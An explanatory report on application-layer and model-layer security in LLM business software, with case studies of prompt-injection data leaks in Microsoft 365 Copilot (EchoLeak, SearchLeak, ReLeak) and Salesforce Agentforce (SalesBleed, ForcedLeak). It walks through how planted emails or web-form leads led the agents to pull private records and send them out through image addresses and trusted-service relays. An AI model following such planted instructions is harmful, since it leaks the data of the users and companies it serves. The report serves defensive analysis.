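# Application-Layer and Model-Layer Risks in Business Software Built on Language Models

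## How a language model becomes part of business software

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces the text most likely to follow. On its own it can answer a question, draft a letter or summarise a page pasted into it. Businesses also want it to look up information and carry out tasks, so they connect it to their email, document stores, customer databases and payment systems. The connecting software finds documents for the model to read, performs the operations the model requests, holds the passwords and keys, and displays the answers.

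A security flaw can therefore be in the model layer or the application layer. The model layer is the trained model itself, including how it responds to prompts in whichever product uses it. The application layer is the software around the model, including retrieval, tools, identities, permissions and the display of output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) separates the two by their consequences. A model that only emits text may produce unsafe content or misinformation, but if the same model has access to files, email and databases, bad text can have effects outside the conversation.

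### One request, step by step

An agent is a model that works through a task by making tool calls, usually on a user's behalf. For example, an online shop's developers might give a customer-service agent two tools. `get_order(order_id)` returns the contents, delivery address and status of an order, and `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back to the card used to pay for it. These are ordinary tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes account lookups by user ID and refunds for lost orders among its first examples of what a tool might do.

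A customer signs in, writes that order 1042 never arrived and asks for a refund. The application begins with retrieval, which means fetching documents or records and placing their text in the model's input. Here it fetches the shop's refund policy and the notes from an earlier support ticket. It then combines the developers' instructions, the descriptions of the two tools, the retrieved passages and the customer's message into one run of text, which the model receives as its input.

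The model returns a tool call containing the name `get_order` and the value 1042, in a fixed format that the application can read. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. For a few tools, such as web search, that code runs on Anthropic's servers, but the vast majority of the traffic goes to functions written by developers at Anthropic's customers. Here, the shop's code reads the request, queries the order database and returns the result to the model as more text. The result shows that the carrier lost the parcel. The model then produces a second call, `issue_refund(1042, 40)`. The shop's code passes it to the payment system, which sends the refund, and the model writes a reply to the customer.

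So ordinary software can inspect the request, and reject it, before it runs. The shop has reason to check, because the model filled in the values. It copied a number from the customer's sentence into the call. If it had put in 1043 instead, the database query would still have run without error.

The query also has to run under some identity. The shop could pass along the customer's identity, but it is often easier to give the agent a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person) that can read and refund any order. RK (2026) argues in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, an opinion article for VentureBeat, that broad keys and overpowered service accounts are the fastest way to get a demo working, and that the same permissions then go into production. RK gives no figures for how often this happens.

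### Whose order, and who may refund it

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, which the shop did when the customer signed in. Authorisation means deciding whether to allow the request, and a correct password is not enough to decide that. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, warns in its *Authorization Cheat Sheet* that authenticated users often have no right to much of what a system can technically do.

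Authorising `get_order(1042)` requires an object-level check of whether this customer may see this order. OWASP illustrates this with a bank whose web address contains an account number. If a user changes 901 to 523 in the address and sees the transactions of account 523, the bank did not check whether that account belonged to that user. Long random numbers would be harder to guess, but OWASP does not consider them a sufficient defence by themselves, since permission to access one object of a given type does not imply permission to access every object of that type.

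A function-level check tests whether the caller may perform this kind of action. Suppose the shop lets customers request refunds but only lets its staff issue them. If a customer gets the agent to call `issue_refund` on her own order, the call passes the object-level check but should fail the function-level one. A support worker who handles only German orders may issue refunds, so her call on a French order passes the function-level check but should fail the object-level one.

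| Tool call | Object-level check | Function-level check |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order(1042)` | May this caller see order 1042? | May this caller look up orders at all? |
| `issue_refund(1042, 40)` | May this caller have order 1042 refunded? | May this caller issue refunds at all? |

Neither check catches a refund of 400 on an order that cost 40. For that the shop needs a further rule about the amount.

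The flaw is called broken object-level authorisation when the first check is missing and broken function-level authorisation when the second is missing. Promptfoo's *OWASP API Security Top 10*, documentation from a company that sells testing tools, applies both terms to language-model software, the first when users get the model to fetch other people's data and the second when they reach privileged functions through the chat. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency issued jointly with the National Security Agency and its Australian counterpart, uses "object-level" only for modifying or deleting an object and calls reading another user's data a "horizontal" flaw. Because `get_order` only reads data, a missing check there is "object-level" only under Promptfoo's broader definition, which covers any access to a specific object.

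These failures are much older than language models. One of CISA's examples is a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files from a single US organisation. According to the advisory, the failures persist because each use case is unique, so a developer cannot fix them by adding a standard library. A shop, for example, needs its own code to check which orders belong to which customer.

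Least privilege, the principle of granting only the minimum access a job requires, limits the damage when that code is missing. OWASP's example is an accountant and a sales representative of equal rank. The accountant should probably not have access to the customer database, and the sales representative should not have access to payroll. Similarly, an agent that only answers questions about deliveries does not need `issue_refund`, and without that tool it cannot issue a refund by mistake. Fixed permissions are less adequate for an agent than for an accountant, however. The shop's agent serves every customer over a working day, so it needs access to every order, but at any given moment it needs only one customer's orders. Fixed permissions cannot express that limit, so the application has to take account of whom the agent is serving.

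### What a refusal covers

The companies that build models train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Jailbreaks come first in most lists of model-layer harms. In *How Much Does Foundation Model Security Matter?*, a post on Promptfoo's blog, Sauter also lists hate speech, invented facts, specialised advice and leaks of personal data from the training set. The leaks happen because models memorise some of their training data. An attacker can recover memorised passages from the model's output, and Natanzi and Tang note that rare or duplicated sequences are especially exposed.

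All of these carry over to any product that uses the model. A model that users can prompt into giving dangerous instructions has that defect whether it runs in a chatbot, a search engine or a shop.

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests according to their subject. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit as a set of objectives that an agent may pursue, and a jailbreak as an attempt to get the agent to pursue an objective outside the set. In the paper's example, a request for help in weaponising anthrax is outside the set whoever makes it, so the agent should refuse even a properly authenticated biologist.

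A request to see order 1043 is routine when it comes from the customer who placed the order, but from anyone else it is an attempt to read a stranger's address and purchases. The wording is the same in both cases and contains nothing that refusal training teaches a model to decline. Siu and colleagues make the same observation about a database query, which may be a legitimate stock check or unauthorised access depending on who initiated it. Training the model to be warier of order lookups would not help the shop much, because the agent's purpose is to look up orders.

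Retrieval raises the same problem before the model generates any text. If the shop's search returns notes from another customer's support ticket, those notes are in the input and may well appear in the answer. Natanzi and Tang point out that such a leak can occur even if the base model is safe, and that a defence against memorisation does not prevent the system from retrieving documents the user should not see. Likewise, perfect access control on the document store does not stop a model from reproducing its training data.

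### Instructions hidden in the data

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is the use of text to override the instructions that an application's developers gave the model. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. Siu and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose developers have told it to keep the company's pricing algorithms confidential, and a customer who tells it to ignore that instruction and explain the algorithms. This differs from a jailbreak, and an agent that resists every jailbreak can still comply, because a pricing algorithm is not inherently dangerous and an internal auditor might have every right to the explanation.

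In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that a model will read, and the model then follows them. The idea goes back to Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to the model could place text where an application was likely to retrieve it, and so affect what the application did for somebody else. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on test applications that they built themselves. They also raised the possibility of an assistant that reads a hostile email, has access to personal data and can send email. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but they were qualitative and used products from early 2023, so they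 do not show how often it would succeed today.

An attacker could plant the text by filing a support ticket with the shop. When a different customer asks a question days later, the software retrieves the ticket and puts its text in the same input as the developers' instructions.

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database executes them instead of treating them as data. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. Language models have no such separation because they only predict what comes next in a sequence of text, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can label the retrieved passages as data, and training can teach the model to prioritise its developers' instructions. David C thinks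 both are worth doing because they make attacks harder, but he sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

An agent also cannot block every instruction from outside, because some of them serve the user's task. A user who asks it to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey the line about the oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection by two conditions, both required: the instruction came from a source that the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The oven temperature meets only the first condition. An order to forward the company's customer data, found in an email that the agent was summarising, meets both. To apply this definition, software would have to determine which piece of text caused an action and whether the action served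 the task. The framework treats both determinations as ideal functions that real systems can only approximate.

### The confused deputy

The problem with the shop's service account is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

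Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler its licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to specify which to use for which file. A program is a confused deputy when it has more authority than its caller and the caller can misuse that authority. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name alone, and they could not pass one for a file they had no right to write to.

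The formal version by Siu and colleagues starts from a list R of permissions. Each entry is a pair, and the pair (a, b) is in R if a may access b. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

or in words, when the agent may access the resource and the user who commands it may not.

In their example, an employee who is properly signed in asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The employee has no permission to access the human-resources database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks. The first pair is therefore missing from R while the second is present, and if the agent runs the query, the employee sees everyone's salary. If the head of payroll made the same request, the first pair would also be present and the query would be legitimate. If the agent had no access, the database would reject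 the query no matter who asked. The leak requires both a privileged agent and an unprivileged user, but no injection, jailbreak or clever wording.

The paper classifies this case as a failure of "source authorisation", which fits badly with its own formula for that property. The formula tests whether the source of a command is authenticated. The employee is authenticated, so an application that tested only that would allow the salary query. The query is wrong because of the missing pair in R.

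The shop's agent meets the condition whenever a customer gives it the number of someone else's order, because the pair (agent, order 1043) is present but (customer, order 1043) is missing. When the resource is the refund function, the same condition describes a failed function-level check.

Quarkslab, a security firm, built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. Its tool took a patient number and returned that patient's history without checking who was asking. A tester signed in as patient 1, requested another patient's history and received it. The firm then added a sentence to the model's instructions limiting it to the signed-in patient, and the same request failed. But when the tester gave the assistant a web page containing a hidden instruction, it returned patient 2's record. The firm then made the tool itself check the requested number against the user of the current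 session. After that change, the hidden instruction failed even when the model was given its original, weaker instructions.

The test used one home-made, deliberately flawed application running on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. A current model might have ignored the hidden text. The tester also supplied the page himself, so no third party was involved, although Quarkslab calls the attack indirect. The comparison in the tool would work with any model, however susceptible to such attacks. Quarkslab's shorter variant removes the patient number from the tool's parameters and reads it from the session, so the model can't supply a wrong one. OpenAI recommends the same design for refunds to reduce the model's work. If the application already has the order number, the developer should pass it in code and give the refund function no parameters.

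### Where the layers meet

Indirect prompt injection belongs partly to each layer. Sauter counts prompt injection as a model-layer vulnerability and its indirect form as an application-layer one. RK goes further: "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." On this view, a better model would solve none of the problems RK lists, including injection. That is right about the overpowered service account and the missing object-level check, but too strong for injection, because attackers could not use planted instructions against a model that never followed them. No such model exists, so the weakness stays in the model and the application determines how much harm it can do.

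David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and judges the potential harm by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. If the shop's agent has no tools, a planted instruction can produce a false or misleading answer. If it has an unrestricted `issue_refund` tool, the attacker can try to get a refund on any order, for any amount. Per-call authorisation would limit the attacker to what the signed-in customer may do, because a check outside the model examines each tool call, with its actual values, before it runs.

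An attacker can still steal data despite the object-level check on `get_order`. Suppose the planted text makes the agent look up the customer's own order and send the details to an outsider. The check passes, as it should, because the customer is allowed to see her order. To prevent exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place an outsider controls, the application has to control where the data may go as well as who may read it.

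## EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers employees' questions about their work using their email, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a startup, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee an email, even if the employee never opened it. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

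The main technical account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by Ravia (2025), the head of the Aim team that found the flaw. *EchoLeak*, a later academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), matches each step of the attack to the safeguard it bypassed. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so the details rest on Aim's account, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

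### From the inbox to an outside server

The attacker has no account at the victim's company and cannot query Copilot, but can email the company's staff. The email must first pass spam and malware filters. Reddy and Gujral assume that it gets through because it is plain text with no malicious attachment.

The email then sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. Aim's researchers wrote their email to match questions on several common workplace topics, and Copilot retrieved it for various topics in their demonstration. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary question would have triggered the attack.

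A permission check guards retrieval, and the email passes because it is in the employee's own mailbox. The check tests only whether the employee may read an item, regardless of who wrote it, so a stranger's text can end up in the same input as confidential files.

Microsoft also runs classifiers, programs trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them from reaching the model. The EchoLeak email read like ordinary business correspondence, and the classifiers let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples for an attack that can be written in any language or tone and on any subject. More examples would probably help only in part, because colleagues and clients send each other instructions all day, and a request meant for the employee can look the same as one the model will act on.

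Once the email was in the model's input, the model followed its instructions and copied sensitive information from the rest of the input into a web address in its answer. A web address can hold extra text after the site's name, and whoever runs the site can record the full address each time a browser requests it. The information therefore leaks only when something requests the address.

Microsoft filtered links to outside sites out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed some of the notations the model could use to write a link. With that gap alone, the attack would have worked only if the employee clicked a link. But the filter had the same gap for images, which browsers request automatically, so no click was necessary.

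The last barrier was the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The browser would have refused to contact the attacker's server, which was not on the list. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch content from an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

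Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, and a citation to the email might have alerted the employee. The email got Copilot to leave that citation out. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Security researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim does not have to open, click or approve anything. The employee still had to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune report, describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but in both technical accounts an employee's question triggers the retrieval. The question did not have to mention the email. Avoiding suspicious links would not have protected anyone, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have.

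### Why the permission check did not help

Microsoft states in its security documentation that Copilot acts on behalf of the signed-in user and can reach only what that user has permission to open. The published accounts of EchoLeak don't contradict this. The attack could leak whatever was in the model's input: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot opened only files that the employee could open, and it did so while answering the employee. The protection on reading therefore worked, although Goldman wrote that the attack bypassed protections meant to ensure that only users can access their own files. The data escaped when the browser displayed the answer.

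The object-level check that fixed Quarkslab's medical assistant would therefore not have helped. Copilot already had one, which correctly allowed access because the employee was entitled to read every file.

Siu and colleagues' formula for a confused deputy gives the same result. When the employee is the user, the pair (user, resource) is in the list of permissions, so Copilot is not a confused deputy. It becomes one if the sender of the email is treated as the user, because Copilot had permission to read the files and the sender did not. To apply the test that way, the software would again have to determine whether the email or the employee's question led to the output.

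Microsoft presents the user's permissions as a limit on the damage an injection can do, but how much they limit it depends on what the victim can access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), an article for administrators, warns that a successful injection against executives could have serious consequences, because Copilot can access everything in Microsoft 365 that they can.

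No equivalent of the permission check applied to outgoing data. The link filter and the content security policy checked whether the browser was allowed to show a link or contact a site, but not whether the address contained text from a private file.

### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls what happened an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an email from outside the company, and the trusted data came from inside it. The email would have stayed within its scope if it had affected only Copilot's summary of that email, but it made Copilot draw on the employee's other documents. Ravia's comparison with older software describes a confused deputy, though Ravia doesn't use that term.

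Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is indirect prompt injection, but considers that category too broad to build defences on. Ravia draws an analogy with buffer overflows, a family of flaws in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. One subtype was named the stack overflow and later got a specific defence, the stack canary, which makes it impossible to exploit in most circumstances. Naming a subtype of prompt injection might similarly lead to a specific check, such as one that looks for outside text referring to internal data. Aim had developed a product of this kind, so it had a commercial interest in the narrower category.

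In a blog post that borrows Ravia's title, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) replies that the pattern is not new and does not need a term. Willison, a software developer, had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. He thinks the underlying fault has always been that models cannot distinguish the sources of the text in their input.

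Willison is right about the mechanism. The word "violation" also suggests that the email crossed a boundary in Copilot between outside mail and internal files, but the model's input had no such boundary. "Scope violation" is still a useful term for what defenders should look for. Checking whether the employee may read a file will never detect one, but checking whether outside text is affecting the use of internal data might.

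### Disclosure and severity

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and then found further security issues around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited for the repair before disclosing the flaw publicly on 11 June 2025. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

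Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, also lists a lower score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no privileges or user action required, and rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk to data integrity, which the National Vulnerability Database did not count.

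Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak, so it is best treated as a demonstrated way to steal data from a widely used business product. Microsoft's advisory reported no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Aim was not aware of any affected customers. Three days after the disclosure, CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that an attacker could automate the attack. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but outsiders cannot check its records, and the attack would leave victims little to notice.

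### Microsoft's layered defences

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail however the model behaves. The article does not put user approval in either class.

| Defence | How it works | Effect |
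|---|---|---|
| Hardened system prompts | The developers' instructions are written to make injection harder | Lowers the odds |
| Spotlighting | The application marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Lowers the odds |
| Prompt Shields | A classifier looks for injected instructions before they affect the answer | Lowers the odds |
| Permissions and sensitivity labels | Administrators restrict which files Copilot may use | Blocks leaks of the files kept out |
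| Removal of known exits | The application blocks images or links that could carry data out | Blocks leaks through those exits |
| User approval | A person has to approve an action, such as sending a drafted email | Blocks the action unless the person approves it |

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible. It regards detecting injections reliably as an open research problem, so it assumes that some will get through and tries to design its products so that those do no harm. Given that assumption, the classifier's failure in EchoLeak was to be expected.

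The failure to stop data from leaving is harder to excuse, because the link filter and the content security policy were fixed rules with no model involved. The filter removed the kinds of link it covered, and the browser contacted only approved sites, but the rules did not cover every route by which data could leave. A deterministic defence protects only the routes its designers have listed, and a product as large as Microsoft 365 has many. Microsoft says that when it repairs a reported flaw, it also looks for variants. It gives the example of a leak through images that the researcher Johann Rehberger reported. EchoLeak also leaked data through images.

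User approval did not apply either. Microsoft requires a person to initiate or approve actions such as sending an email, which Copilot could not do by itself. But displaying an answer required no approval, and in EchoLeak displaying the answer was enough to send the data.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a matrix. They expect a strict content security policy, a controlled relay for images, a list of permitted addresses or human review to stop the zero-click leak. They do not expect labels on outside text alone to stop it. Their ratings are theoretical, as they ran no experiments, and one rating conflicts with their own text. In the matrix, they rate limiting Copilot to internal sources by default as failing to stop the leak, but they write in the text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The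 text is more convincing, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives.

Microsoft has been working on a control of this kind since at least April 2025. In a roadmap entry from that month, which Ferreira (2025) reposted in *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)*, Microsoft promised "deterministic protection" against injections from unfamiliar domains, with release planned for that June. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that excludes outside senders' email from Copilot's input. A preview began in June 2026, but Microsoft has moved the general release from July 2026 to January 2027.

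When Office 365 for IT Pros tested the preview, Copilot could no longer find external emails that were still in the inbox. The block applied to old messages as well as new ones. It also treated mail from a related company as external if that company had a separate Microsoft 365 account, even when the two had set up a formal trust relationship. The bigger drawback is that much of what employees want to ask about comes from clients and suppliers. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives. The setting covers only email, but Microsoft's overview notes that an injection can also arrive in a shared document or a web page.

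Microsoft's Defender service now also quarantines messages that it identifies as prompt injections before they reach the mailbox (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026). Customers on Defender's higher-tier plan get this by default. It can stop an attack earlier than the classifiers inside Copilot, but like them it has to recognise the injection, so it reduces the risk without eliminating it.

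### Whether the repair reached the cause

Gruss attributed EchoLeak to the way agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thought a lasting fix would need either models that separate instructions from data more clearly or mandatory controls in the applications around them. Researchers found several more leaks in Copilot products in 2026, which give some indication of how far Microsoft's repairs went.

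The first, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, not Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis, the data-security company that found it, describes a one-click attack in *Reprompt*. A link to the real Copilot site could contain a prompt, which Copilot ran when the page opened as if the user had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard against putting private details into web requests, but it covered only the initial request. Later requests could carry data to the attacker's server, which could reply with further instructions. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Reprompt provides little evidence about the EchoLeak repair because the product and entry point were different, but it is another case of a safeguard that covered only some of the ways data could leave.

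Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a closer case, in which the same kind of link worked on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which can reach an employee's email, calendar and company files. Copilot was supposed to neutralise any image in an answer before it could load, but it did so only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model produced it, so by then it had already requested the image. As in EchoLeak, the content security policy allowed the browser to contact a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address, this time Bing's image search instead of part of Teams.

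Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak disclosure, and Microsoft has fixed the flaw. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated it critical but scored it at only 6.5. Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak used an approved service to relay data, which suggests that the EchoLeak fix blocked one such route and left others open. SearchLeak also shows a gap in defences that target outside content. Blocking external email would not have stopped it, because the attacker's text arrived as the employee's own query.

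The most direct evidence is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed on 3 December 2026. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sends an email that the employee need not open, and Copilot retrieves it when the employee makes an ordinary request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a saved file link or code. Copilot's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers know of no exploitation. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes their verdict that "too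 little progress has been made."

The researchers sell security products, but ReLeak supports their main point. About eighteen months after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, an outsider's email could still enter the model's input beside private files, and the model could still act on it. The layers do make attacks harder. Aim's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to find EchoLeak, and both EchoLeak and SearchLeak required a chain of several weaknesses. But as long as outside text can direct what the model does with internal data, an attacker needs only one way of sending that data out that Microsoft has failed to block.

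## SalesBleed, a public web form that exposed Salesforce customer records

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, a database where a company keeps records of its customers, deals and potential customers. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with those records. On 24 September 2026 the security company Zenity Labs published a set of flaws in Agentforce that it named SalesBleed. As in EchoLeak, an outsider planted text that made a company's assistant leak data. In SalesBleed, the outsider submitted the text through a sales-enquiry form on a public website, and it was stored in the customer database, where an agent later read it.

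### From a web form to the agent

Salesforce's standard Web-to-Lead feature lets businesses put a "contact us" form on their website and saves each submission as a lead, a database record of a potential customer. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes how Zenity's researchers hid instructions in such a submission. The record could go unnoticed for a long time, according to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report. The attack began only when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent read the record, treated the hidden instructions as part of its task and started looking up other records.

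A database record can carry a prompt injection even though it consists of separate fields with fixed labels. The application copies the contents of those fields into the model's input, where they are ordinary text, like an email or a web page. *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the model in an earlier attack on Agentforce could not distinguish such data from instructions. A form that is safe against SQL injection can therefore still let a prompt injection through.

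Checking what people type into the form helps with only some fields. A telephone field can reject anything that isn't a number, but a field that asks what the customer wants has to accept ordinary sentences.

The form is meant for people without accounts, so the attacker could create a lead without signing in, and did nothing else. The employee signed in and started the agent, which made the queries. Authentication worked at every step where Salesforce required it. Permission to submit an enquiry was never meant to include influence over the agent, but the agent's model could not enforce that limit.

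A lead is also more useful to an attacker than an email that a search may or may not retrieve, because somebody in the sales department is supposed to deal with it. The record stays in the database afterwards, so, as Antipov points out, each new request about the same lead gives the attacker's instructions another chance to work. Neither Poireault nor Antipov reports how often the instructions worked in Zenity's tests.

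### What the agent could look up

In the demonstration, the agent searched the CRM database with a tool called Query Records. The tool belonged to the General CRM subagent, an Agentforce component for general work on customer records. The agent supplied the company names and deal sizes requested in the planted text, and Antipov also lists email addresses. Deal sizes are stored in the records of existing customers, which Salesforce calls accounts, rather than in a stranger's enquiry. The subagent could read accounts as well as leads.

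According to Zenity's report, which Poireault quotes, the injection could have requested "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", which in a typical deployment includes accounts, contacts and more. The attacker's wording determined what the agent looked for within the limits of the tool's permissions. If the tool had been able to return only the lead that the employee had asked about, the attacker would have received only the enquiry he had submitted.

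The reports differ on whose permissions limited the agent's access. Antipov writes that the agent could reach records within the rights of the employee using it. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, attributes the access to legitimate permissions granted to the agent itself. The difference matters to a company estimating its exposure. If the employee's permissions set the limit, a request from a junior salesperson exposes less than one from the head of sales; otherwise, the same data is at risk whoever asks. In either case, as with EchoLeak, an object-level check would have allowed the queries if the employee was entitled to see the accounts.

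Zenity ran its demonstration in a research environment, and a company that had restricted its agent more tightly would have exposed less data. Still, company names and deal sizes are sensitive because a competitor could use them to work out which customers to approach and what they pay.

### The way out and the repair

Salesforce had a control called Trusted URLs, meant to keep data from leaving through an agent's answers. *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, an article by the security vendor PromptArmor, explains how it works. Before the Salesforce web app displays an answer, the software replaces any web address not on the company's trusted list with a placeholder. An image address that contains stolen data should therefore never reach the browser.

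Zenity found outside addresses that the control failed to catch. The agent put CRM data into such an address, and the employee's browser contacted it automatically while displaying the answer. A second route used Slack, the workplace messaging service, which automatically opens links to show previews. Neither route required a click. Antipov reports that Agentforce could display a message that security policies had blocked the content when the request had already gone out.

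Agentforce also had a ready-made action for replying to a Slack conversation, which could post without asking the employee to confirm and without making clear who had started the action. An attacker could plant a lead that made Agentforce send the company's own staff phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or other information. Employees would have reason to trust these messages because they came from an internal tool. The attack relied on the missing confirmation step and did not require the agent to leak any data.

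Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce remediated the issues by fully fixing the bypass of Trusted URLs on 18 August. That fix stopped the data leak, but the Slack repairs took longer. 三村 reports that the fixes were confirmed on 19 August for Trusted URLs, 20 August for showing who was behind a Slack message, and 21 September for the complete set, including a requirement that the user approve a post before it goes out. Zenity published its findings on 24 September and says the chain it described no longer works.

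Public material shows no sign that anyone used SalesBleed for a real theft. The flaws have no CVE number, so a company that relies on the public CVE register to learn of weaknesses in its suppliers' products would not have found them there.

### ForcedLeak, one year earlier

Salesforce had enforced Trusted URLs in response to an earlier attack through the same type of form. Noma Security, another security company, reported that attack on 28 July 2025 and called it ForcedLeak. It had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

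The first steps were the same as in SalesBleed. A stranger submitted a lead containing instructions, an employee later asked the agent about the lead, and the agent followed the instructions. In Noma's demonstration, the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* notes that the policy's list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired. Attackers could have exploited this to make the browser send the data to a site that Salesforce's rules treated as safe.

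By 8 September 2025 Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and begun enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* quotes the company's statement that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". In the same statement, Salesforce called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It did not claim to have stopped the injection, and The Hacker News describes enforcing Trusted URLs as an additional defence for when an injection succeeds.

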